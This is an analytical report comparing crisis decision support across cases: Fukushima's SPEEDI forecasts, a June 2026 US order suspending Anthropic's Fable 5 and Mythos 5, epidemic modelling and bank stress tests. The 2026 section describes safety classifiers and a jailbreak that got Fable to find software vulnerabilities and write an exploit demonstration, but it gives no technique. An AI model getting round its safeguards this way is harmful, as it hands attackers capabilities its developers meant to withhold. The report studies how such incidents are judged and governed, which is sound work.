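On 16 March the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, asked the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, to evaluate radiation measurements. Nobody at his meeting mentioned SPEEDI, but the science ministry decided that the commission should now run the system, informed the commission orally and sent over two operators. The commission thought it had only gained permission to use SPEEDI.

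Its scientists then estimated the missing release data by dividing the dose rate measured at a place by the rate SPEEDI calculated there for a release of one becquerel an hour. For example, if SPEEDI calculated 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ microsieverts an hour and a monitoring car measured 20 microsieverts an hour, the estimated release would be about 10¹⁶ becquerels an hour.

The commission had its first results at about 9 a.m. on 23 March. In some places outside the evacuation zone, an infant's thyroid could have received more than 100 millisieverts, the level at which the guidelines called for iodine tablets. The commission reported this to the prime minister's office and published the results, the first SPEEDI output the public had seen, at about 9 p.m., twelve days after the earthquake.

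Kan's advisers decided not to widen the zone immediately, because the estimate assumed that people were outdoors all day. Tests of children in three municipalities later that month found none above the screening level. On 22 April the government told people in the most contaminated areas beyond the circle, including Iitate, to leave within a month.

Politicians disagreed about why publication took so long. Seiki Soramoto, a lawmaker who had advised Kan, accused the prime minister's office of hiding the data because it didn't understand them. Goshi Hosono, another adviser, replied that the early data were inaccurate and that he first saw them on 23 March (both quoted in Digges, 2011). The Investigation Committee at first reported that someone at a ministry meeting on 15 March feared that publication would cause confusion, but it withdrew this after other participants denied it. Evidence of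 reluctance is stronger for April, when the agencies nearly agreed to keep the forecasts with assumed releases secret on the grounds that they would confuse people. But on 25 April Edano ordered the release of everything, and the agencies finished publishing the forecasts by 3 May.

### The disagreement between the inquiries

Reports by the Investigation Committee and a private commission, and the government's report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, all concluded that officials should have used SPEEDI to plan the evacuation. But according to Chino, the parliamentary inquiry, NAIIC, found that SPEEDI's calculations were of limited use for evacuation decisions and wanted better emergency monitoring instead. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, had called the forecasts "a mere weather report".

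The Investigation Committee accepted that SPEEDI could not define the evacuation zones without data on the radioactive release. But it argued that the predicted direction of the plume could still have helped officials decide which direction people should evacuate.

The cost-loss rule supports this distinction. Choosing one road over another is usually a minor inconvenience, so even a modest chance that the plume will follow one of them is a good reason to take the other. Moving a whole town is disruptive and expensive, so officials needed some idea of the actual dose before ordering people to leave. More than 80,000 evacuees were still in shelters or temporary homes three years later, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned* (2014).

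The forecasts also had to be accurate. Chino compared them with readings from local monitoring posts, which the prefecture published in September 2012. SPEEDI predicted the path of the plume from the 12 March explosion almost correctly. On 15 and 16 March it captured the plume's turns but was often two or three hours late. It did badly on the mornings of 12 and 13 March, when there was almost no wind. Chino worked for the agency that developed the model, but the measurements he used were public.

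His test was still easier than the situation officials faced, because he knew roughly when the large releases had occurred. On the morning of 15 March, an official would have seen that the plume was due to swing from the south to the north-west within a day, but would not have known which hours would be the worst. However, high readings at the gate showed that a release was under way, and at 6:51 a.m. NISA had received a map predicting fallout to the north-west over the 24 hours from 9 a.m. Together, the readings and the map were probably enough to justify keeping people off the roads to the north-west that afternoon.

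The Investigation Committee is therefore more convincing on routes and timing, and NAIIC is more convincing on the size of the zones. The circular evacuation zones were a reasonable first step because they needed no forecast and protected people whichever way the wind blew. The order to evacuate the 3 km circle came at least 12 hours before the first major releases. But most of the contamination on land lay along a track reaching about 50 km north-west of the plant, and a circle with a 50 km radius would have covered more than six times the area of the 20 km zone.

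Better use of SPEEDI might not have measurably improved health. The wind carried about 80% of the radioactive material out over the Pacific. According to the National Research Council, people in Namie and Iitate may have received 10–50 millisieverts in the first year, compared with 1–10 for most people in the prefecture. The World Health Organization expected any resulting increase in disease to be too small to detect.

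### Which parts failed

| Part of decision support | How it performed in March 2011 |
|---|---|
| Data feed | Weather data were available, but plant data stopped on the first day |
| Models | Worked, usually with errors of a few hours |
| Trained people | Operators did well, but most officials did not know how to use a map without doses |
| Track record | None from a major accident |
| Channel | Forecasts reached several agencies, but not the prime minister or most evacuees |
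| Decision threshold | Existed for doses, which SPEEDI could not supply without release data |

When the data feed failed, officials could no longer use the thresholds. They knew what to do at 100 millisieverts, but had no rule for a map that showed only which places would receive more radiation than others. Drills based on the assumption that SPEEDI would have release data had not prepared them for this. In *Prediction without Anticipation*, Sugawara and Juraku argue that such exercises, and prediction technology itself, can narrow the range of futures that planners consider.

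Kan told parliament in June 2011 that he had not known what information was available. In slides from 2021, Juraku argues that SPEEDI lacked a step in which experts weighed its output alongside other evidence and advised the decision-maker. Such an expert could have told Kan that the maps were fairly good for choosing the safest road, even though they could not be used to estimate the dose. The science ministry later admitted failings but said it had followed the emergency plan by ordering forecasts based on assumed figures and notifying other agencies, according to *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data*.

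Even with good advice, the prime minister would have struggled to reach the evacuees, because telephone lines were so poor that most municipalities learned of the evacuation orders from television and other media.

### The regulator's decision to rely on measurements

In 2016 Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, decided that officials would no longer use SPEEDI to choose protective measures and would base evacuations on radiation measurements instead. The authority argued that forecasts were unreliable, and that moving people based on an uncertain one could cause confusion and increase their exposure. In March that year, a council of ministers took a completely different view of SPEEDI's use, according to Juraku and Sugawara in *Critical Analysis of “SPEEDI” Controversy*. After municipalities with nuclear plants asked to use forecasts, the government let local authorities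 do so on their own responsibility.

The authority's concern is reasonable, because if a forecast is three hours late, people who would have been safer indoors may drive into the plume. But instruments can detect a plume only once it has arrived, and they may not survive the disaster. In 2011 systematic monitoring began only on 15 March, three days after the first explosion.

The Science Council of Japan's *Proposals from Academia for More Resilient Nuclear Disaster Countermeasures* (2023) makes both objections. It adds that many other countries plan to use forecasts, and that scientists have learned much more about forecast errors since 2011. It calls the arrangement for local authorities "abnormal" because national law makes the regulator responsible for protecting the public. It proposes a single set of national guidelines on when to trust a forecast, and a standing system through which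 scientists would advise the authority during an accident.

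## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, a company warned senior US officials by telephone about an AI model, and a day later the Commerce Department issued an order that took two models offline worldwide. During the Fukushima accident, the forecasts that Japan's government had paid for never reached the prime minister. The US officials did receive the warning, but they and Anthropic, which developed the models, disagreed about how serious the problem was and had no agreed way to find out.

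### The two models and their safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. In April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic had announced an earlier model with similar abilities and judged it too good at finding vulnerabilities for general release. Anthropic therefore relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep the public from using abilities it considered dangerous.

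The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block those that look like part of a cyberattack. Attacks are hard to recognize because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A blocked request goes to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8.

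A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. The mildest kind unlocks only tasks that the classifiers block as a precaution. A more serious kind unlocks a particular harmful ability, and a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had warned at the launch that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks.

### From the release to the order

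Anthropic told the US government several times that it planned to release Fable, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. On the day of the release, Xander Davies, who leads such testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

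On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so officials had some reason to take the warning seriously. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

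Accounts differ on how much warning and explanation Anthropic received on Friday. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and described the reason only as a national security threat.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including citizens of US allies and Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

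| Date | Event | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | Tests by Anthropic, outside groups and the US and UK governments |
| 11 June | Amazon warns officials | Amazon's unpublished report |
| 12 June | Order takes effect | The same report, and Anthropic's quick comparison with other models |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 cleared for listed organisations | Two weeks of review by Anthropic, Amazon and the government |
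| 30 June | Controls lifted | A wider comparison of models, and government tests of old and new safeguards |
| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 restored | The same |

### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), carried by the Miami Herald. An official gave a further reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

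David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports him as saying that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that Anthropic had itself wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos's abilities minor. He said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem.

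The news outlet Semafor also reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other agencies had done no review, and said the law did not require one.

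These reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, but it could only wait for weak government systems to improve. Officials had a strong reason to act that day if a hostile group was already using the jailbreak, but they have not published any evidence that one was.

Some critics suspected that the order was politically motivated. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two were in court. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. The public evidence is not enough to establish whether there was one, but the dispute gave each side a reason to distrust the other's claims.

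### Anthropic's evidence

On the evening of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor, relatively simple and already known. Anthropic had reviewed what it believed was the Amazon report and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

Anthropic published a fuller comparison on 30 June. Many weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

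Anthropic is an interested party. It had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation above $900 billion, and every day the models were offline hurt its business. It also chose which models to compare and ran the tests. Some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of the Amazon report that Anthropic had given her and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, though some worked for companies, such as Nvidia, that had access to Mythos.

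The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have achieved by developing the technique further. The British testers first got malicious answers to single questions, then needed two more days to get the model to carry out some multi-step attacks.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique, a minor jailbreak, more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

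### The case for acting first and checking later

Officials did not have Anthropic's full comparison on 12 June, and they could reasonably doubt a company's assurances about its own product. They could also reverse a shutdown, but not a successful attack on a power grid. The cost-loss rule helps show when a shutdown makes sense.

Suppose that withdrawing the models costs $1 billion and would prevent a cyberattack that does $200 billion of damage. Under the cost-loss rule, the government should withdraw them if the probability of the attack is above 0.5%. But L is only the loss that acting avoids. If attackers could do almost as much damage with other models, withdrawing these two might avoid only $2 billion of it, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

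An official who was 80% sure that Anthropic was right about the other models would expect the shutdown to avoid about $42 billion of damage (20% of $200 billion plus 80% of $2 billion). The threshold would be about 2.4%. These figures are invented, but they show why a government might sensibly withdraw a model while it still thinks the developer is probably right.

The same reasoning supports a quick check, because confirming Anthropic's claim would raise the threshold from 2.4% to 50%. A pause of a day or two was therefore much easier to justify than keeping Fable offline for 18 days. A longer closure made more sense if the government needed the time to protect its own systems, but officials have not reported how they used the time.

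The shutdown also caused harm beyond lost sales. Defenders lost Mythos as well as Fable, and British politicians complained that hospitals and researchers had lost access overnight. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models.

### What officials lacked

The officials had no common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Sacks considered any bypass of Fable's safeguards serious because of what the underlying model could do, while Anthropic judged the bypass by what Amazon had actually obtained. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision for lacking an agreed threshold.

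They also had no standing process for checking a claim within hours. Anthropic completed its first comparison with other models on the day of the order, so a neutral team with Amazon's report and access to the same models might have checked the claims overnight. CAISI may have done something similar, as Kessler implied, but the government has not published an assessment or said whether anyone tested Amazon's claims before Lutnick signed the order.

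In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that this gap would matter even if the government's technical case was sound, because officials seemed to be taking one company's word over another's. He wants Congress to create an agency to review such claims, with legal powers designed for AI emergencies. Critics object that companies or politicians could capture the agency. Rasser replies that one company's unverified claim had already led to a worldwide shutdown with no such agency in place.

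Third, there was no remedy between leaving the models alone and shutting them down. Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act, which let him act quickly by private letter but was not written for this purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the law applies, because a foreign user who sends a prompt to an American server receives an answer, not the software. A customer sued on similar grounds on 23 June.

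The letter was aimed at foreigners, although the reported flaw was in safeguards that applied to every user. It also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Anthropic might have been able to widen Fable's classifiers for a few days so that almost all cybersecurity questions went to the weaker model. Nobody has shown that the two sides discussed this, and officials might not have trusted safeguards they thought were broken.

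On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 without a licence but kept the controls on Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. If officials had prepared such a list beforehand, the organisations defending important networks might have lost access for a few hours instead of two weeks.

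### The proposed severity scale

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common scale for jailbreaks. The first two of the scale's four criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Even experts work much faster |
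| Breadth | Works for one narrow task | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skill and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Already public |

An early draft, which Anthropic published after Fable's return, adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it.

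If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe, but one that led a model to find it today would be rated 0 because every security scanner already detects it.

Under this rule, Amazon's finding would probably rate 0 if Anthropic's comparison is correct. That rating may be right, but Anthropic, which lost the argument in June, wrote the rule. A government might reasonably give more weight to signs that a technique could be extended, even if the first examples were trivial.

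The scale would also be of limited use unless someone independent applied it. Adam Gleave, whose non-profit FAR.AI tests models for many developers, and his co-author report that companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and set their own timetables for fixes (Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). The draft also doesn't set a level at which a government should withdraw a model. Anthropic has promised only to start responding immediately to the most severe jailbreaks and to have a team monitor the main channels for reporting them day and night.

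The scale does not seem to have become an industry standard, and researchers have not settled on one measure. Anthropic invited comments on the draft, but no final version or formal adoption is apparent. In November, *CyberDualEval* (2026) proposed a different four-level scale, which estimates how much work would remain to turn a model's answer into a working attack. It rates individual requests instead of jailbreaks, so the two scales could be used together.

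### The testing centre and the executive order

The government had some standing capacity. CAISI already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, and Anthropic says it had worked with government partners on such tests for nearly two years. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, that there had been "no preparatory work". The earlier cooperation probably helped the two sides reach an agreement in 18 days, since government testers could examine the old and new safeguards without having to learn from scratch how they worked.

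The tests before release were designed to inform the launch, and they gave officials no rule for responding when another company, Amazon, reported a problem two days later. The government had let the launch go ahead, but then treated the product as a national security threat. Amazon's report may have justified the change, but officials have not explained which part of their earlier assessment it overturned.

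President Trump had also signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before the shutdown. The order directed agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a secret benchmark of hacking ability determines which models the framework covers, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the benchmark and decides which models meet it. The federation wants independent research centres to assess the benchmark, because nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes.

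The framework did not exist yet in June, and it might not have helped much if it had. Such a benchmark measures how dangerous a model's abilities are, and both sides already agreed that the underlying model was very good at hacking. They disagreed about whether Amazon's jailbreak had made those abilities available to the public.

The executive order also stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing, but in practice companies now have good reason to cooperate. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to selected partners at the government's request, and received permission for a general release on 8 July. Kessler told Congress that companies knew his bureau had other tools if they did not cooperate voluntarily. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner accepts that the action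 against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and then kept it secret.

The testing centre has since become weaker in some ways. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, the government hired and dismissed a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is running it for now.

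Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think the connection could bring it more influence and money. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Without those reports, outsiders have no record to use in judging whether the centre's advice on the next jailbreak deserves more trust than the developer's.

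## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all seven cases people relied on something that existed before the crisis, and in all seven they lacked something they needed.

| Case | Already in place | Missing | Time to first usable product | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecasting | Data, models, staff, scores, a channel and rules for warnings | Reliable forecasts of rapid intensification | Three hours from the start of each forecast cycle | Large: forecasts change protective spending |
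| Berlin and Cuba, 1961–62 | Analysts, war plans, spy planes and photo interpreters | A track record for analysis of nuclear war | Two days from the Cuban photographs to the president | Large for intelligence, small for systems analysis |
| Epidemic modelling, 2020 | Influenza models and, in Britain, a committee of modellers | Counts of infections and a clear policy goal | Four days for a first estimate, nine weeks for Report 9 | Large in Britain, but late |
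| COVID-19 Forecast Hub | Influenza forecasters, shared formats and a link to the CDC | Past data on the disease and forecasts for different policies | About three weeks | Unclear, though many officials saw the forecasts |
| Systemic financial risk | Bank examiners with legal access to data | A map of who owed what to whom | Almost eight months from Lehman's failure to the stress test results | Large: banks raised the capital they lacked |
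| Fukushima, 2011 | A forecasting system, operators and dose limits | Data on the release and a route to the prime minister | The same afternoon | None on the evacuation orders |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Tests before release | A severity scale and a quick neutral check | One day for Anthropic's own comparison, while the government published none | Small at first, larger when officials lifted the controls |

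Speed explains little about whether a system influenced decisions. Japan's SPEEDI system had forecasts ready within hours, but they did not influence any evacuation orders. The 2009 bank stress test took far longer and changed what banks did.

### How quickly people assembled the six parts

The cases partly support the hypothesis that models and software can be built in days or weeks, while data access, trained people, trust and thresholds take years. If this were always true, a government could put off writing software and spend its money on agreements and staff. The table below ranks the parts roughly from fastest to slowest, but the range within each row is wide.

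| Part | Quick example | Slow example |
|---|---|---|
| Models and software | Days, for epidemic models adapted from influenza | About five years, for the first version of SPEEDI |
| Channel | One evening, for Amazon's call to US officials | More than 20 years, between the Royal Navy's first mathematical study of convoys and Blackett's appointment |
| Data feed | Weeks, for counts of hospital patients in Britain | About 12 years, for data on repo loans arranged directly between firms |
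| Decision threshold | Two months, for the capital test of American banks | Still missing when Silicon Valley Bank failed |
| Trained people | Weeks, when specialists moved from a related field | Years, for interpreters of Soviet missile sites |
| Track record | One season, for DeepMind's hurricane model | Decades, for the official hurricane forecast |

The best evidence that models can be produced quickly comes from Britain's epidemic modellers. Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues report in *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (2021) that a complex model often takes six months or even several years to develop, but that modellers in 2020 had results within days. Most adapted existing frameworks, and one group reused a model of how influenza spreads from place to place.

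"Days" is therefore the time it took to adapt an existing model. Models took much longer when there was nothing to adapt. RAND took almost three years to go from the Air Staff's questions about bomber bases to a full report, although it briefed the Air Force on its results earlier.

A model that others had checked also took longer to produce than a first result. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of a UK government technical report, explains that only the larger research groups could move staff to COVID-19 quickly, and that in the first weeks the committee had too few independent results to compare properly. It also states that robust modelling was impossible until reliable data arrived.

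Software for sharing forecasts was set up almost as fast. Nicholas Reich's team began collecting COVID-19 forecasts in mid-March 2020, and by early April its online archive was the official source for the CDC's forecast page, according to *The Zoltar forecast archive* (2020). By the end of May the archive held more than 17 million rows of data from 45 models. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub dates its first combined forecasts to 13 April, a week after its launch.

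The next such project should be even faster. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes free software for collecting, checking, combining and scoring forecasts from many teams. They built it because forecasting hubs are complex and slow to set up from scratch. Nearly two dozen hubs now use it, including the CDC's influenza contest.

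Data access fits the hypothesis less well. Neil Ferguson's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) records that Public Health England and his centre signed a data-sharing contract on 5 March 2020, less than two months after the centre began work on the virus. The committee's secretariat sent the contract to every modelling group at the same time. Ferguson thinks Britain's surveillance was far from adequate before 16 March but then became one of the most comprehensive in any country. By that summer, his team was using national surveys that tested random samples of people.

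Other data remained unavailable for years. Van Kleef, Van Bortel and colleagues surveyed the teams behind 66 COVID-19 modelling studies in four European countries (*Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making*, 2025). The teams reported that relevant data were missing for 40 of the studies, most often because nobody had ever collected them (27 studies). Slow procedures affected nine studies, and privacy or ethical restrictions affected seven.

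Researchers particularly lacked current data on how often people met and what they thought of the rules. The shortage didn't ease with time. Data were missing for 13 of 24 studies in the first half of 2020 and for 14 of 21 after June 2021. All the teams belonged to one research consortium and judged for themselves what was missing, so the exact shares may not apply elsewhere. Still, a contract can quickly give researchers access to data that a hospital already collects, but not to survey data that nobody has collected.

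Trained people could move between fields more easily than the hypothesis suggests. A physicist built one of the best models in the Forecast Hub, and Blackett had recruited scientists who knew little about convoys. Experience mattered more for judging other people's work and explaining it to officials. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues attribute some of the British committee's productivity to members who had worked together for years and could discuss technical details without first agreeing on the basics.

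They also credit the committee's secretariat, a group of civil servants with scientific training. When a department asked a vague question, the secretariat turned it into one that modellers could answer, then translated the results back into advice. Without this link, they write, the committee would have been "an academic forum". Even so, according to the UK government's chapter, early requests were often for predictions of the future, and officials learned only gradually what models could do.

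One telephone call can open a channel, as Amazon showed in June 2026, but it does not give the recipient a way to check what the caller says. A track record helps with this, and it is the only part of decision-support capacity that depends entirely on events. DeepMind's hurricane model acquired one in a single season because the season produced many forecasts and the National Hurricane Center already had a way to score them.

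Thresholds need little technical work, but somebody with authority has to choose them. At a meeting on 10 March 2020, Ferguson asked officials from the prime minister's office whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. In an email that evening, he wrote that if the government could not accept the projected deaths, "that message needs to come down from the top now". He thought the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation and then find the consequences intolerable in the middle of a national crisis. The government changed course within a week. American bank regulators, by contrast, chose a new minimum for common equity within two months, because they had the authority to set it and a deadline.

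The Cuban missile crisis, the Forecast Hub, hurricane forecasting and the 2026 order broadly fit the hypothesis. In each, people produced a new analysis or model fairly quickly, while the skills, trust or agreed rules behind it either took years to develop or were missing. The long delay in collecting repo data also fits. But British epidemic data and the bank stress test show that data access and thresholds can be settled in weeks or months, and SPEEDI and RAND's bomber study show that models can take years to build.

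In general, parts of decision-support capacity were slow to build when they required long experience or another organisation's consent. A crisis can make organisations agree much faster, as it did in Britain in March 2020, but it cannot supply ten years of experience.

### When improvisation worked

The bank stress test and the Forecast Hub were the most successful improvisations, and both were built mostly from parts that already existed. The regulators also had a legal right to the banks' data, and the Hub's forecasters could download death counts that others published. The volunteers of the COVID Tracking Project had no legal right to data, so their data could never be better than what the states posted on their own websites.

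Both groups also had time to correct mistakes. The Hub averaged its models for more than three months before it switched to the median, and it could follow a bad forecast with a better one the next week. Earlier emergency loans and guarantees gave the bank regulators their ten weeks.

The decision to impose a lockdown allowed much less time. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues show why with a short calculation, which they illustrate with the debate over relaxing the rules at Christmas 2020. While few people are immune, infections multiply over t days by about

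e^(γ(R − 1)t)

Here R is again the reproduction number, and γ is the rate at which people stop being infectious. Suppose R is R₁, above 1, for t₁ days without restrictions, and then R₂, below 1, for t₂ days of lockdown. Infections return to their original level when the growth and the decline cancel out:

t₂ = t₁ × (R₁ − 1) ÷ (1 − R₂)

If R is 2 before a lockdown and 0.8 during it, each day of delay takes five days of lockdown to undo. An approximate answer on Monday may therefore be more useful than a careful one on Friday, provided the decision-maker knows how approximate it is.

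People who improvised decision support during a crisis often failed to make clear how uncertain the models were. *How does policy modelling work in practice?*, a global study of epidemic modelling in health crises, asked participants to name their biggest mistake. Their answers included relying on a single model and letting policymakers express more certainty than the models justified. The White House risked both mistakes when it presented the Seattle institute's projections in March 2020. Britain's committee reduced both risks by asking at least two groups to analyse each policy question independently.

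### When standing capacity failed

Capacity built in advance can be designed for the wrong crisis. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and nobody had properly tested it. The government did not apply or adapt the strategy, and eventually abandoned it. Britain also had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that could expand quickly in a large outbreak.

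But preparation for influenza had also produced the committee and the simulation that British modellers adapted so quickly. That preparation helped with questions that all respiratory epidemics raise, such as how infections spread through households and schools. It did harm where planners had settled on mitigation in advance. The same programme can therefore help one part of decision support and harm another.

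Preparation can also create false confidence. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the world's best prepared for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) lists this belief among the reasons governments failed to appreciate the threat in early 2020.

In other cases the preparation suited the crisis but failed at a single point. SPEEDI lacked reactor data and a dependable route to the prime minister. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors and Louisiana's officials before Katrina had adequate warning but acted too late. A better model would not have solved any of these problems.

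Some of the inquiry's recommendations address such weaknesses. They include a nationwide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published results, and outside experts who can challenge the official view. These exercises are most useful if they include failures, such as a loss of data, which Japan's SPEEDI drills left out.

### A rule for building early

A simple rule can help a government decide whether to build a piece of decision support now or improvise it later. It should build early if

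p·q·(D + S) > K + m·t

The left side is the expected benefit. p is the chance that the crisis happens in the period considered, and q is the chance that the capacity then fits the crisis and people use it. D is the loss that earlier answers would avoid, and S is the improvisation cost the government would save. On the right side, K is the cost of building the capacity, m is the yearly cost of maintaining it, and t is the number of years it has to wait.

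Suppose the crisis has a 20% chance of happening, having answers earlier would avoid $1 billion of losses, and improvising would cost $30 million. Building the capacity in advance costs $20 million, and maintaining it costs $5 million a year for the five years before it might be needed. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the cases.

| Chance that the capacity fits and people use it (q) | Expected benefit ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Build early? |
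|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,030 = 103 | 20 + 5 × 5 = 45 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,030 = 20.6 | 20 + 5 × 5 = 45 | No |

The two sides are equal when q is about 0.22. Planners often argue about p, the chance of a disaster, but in several of the cases the estimate of q was weaker. Japan, for example, was right to expect that it might one day have a serious nuclear accident, but wrong to expect that officials would have the data SPEEDI needed and would use its maps.

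Money spent on raising q can be a better investment than the original system. Suppose exercises in using the system add $2 million a year to the upkeep and raise q from 0.1 to 0.3. The total cost rises from $45 million to $55 million and the expected benefit from $20.6 million to $61.8 million, so a system that was not worth building without the exercises becomes worthwhile with them.

The rule works best when applied to each part separately, since D depends on how long that part would take to improvise. Preparing a program that modellers could adapt in four days avoids only four days' worth of losses, but preparing a data-sharing agreement that would take a year could avoid much more. Building capacity in advance is also easier to justify when people use it in ordinary times. The National Hurricane Center faces storms every year, so p is close to 1, and its staff learn each season what does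 not work.

The formula includes all t years of upkeep even if the crisis comes early, which slightly overstates the cost. It also counts unused capacity as merely wasted, but Britain's experience suggests that such capacity can do harm by making people feel safe.

### Voters and the incentive to prepare

Governments may build too little capacity even when the rule calls for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, adjusting for lasting differences between counties and for national swings between elections.

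Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. If relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

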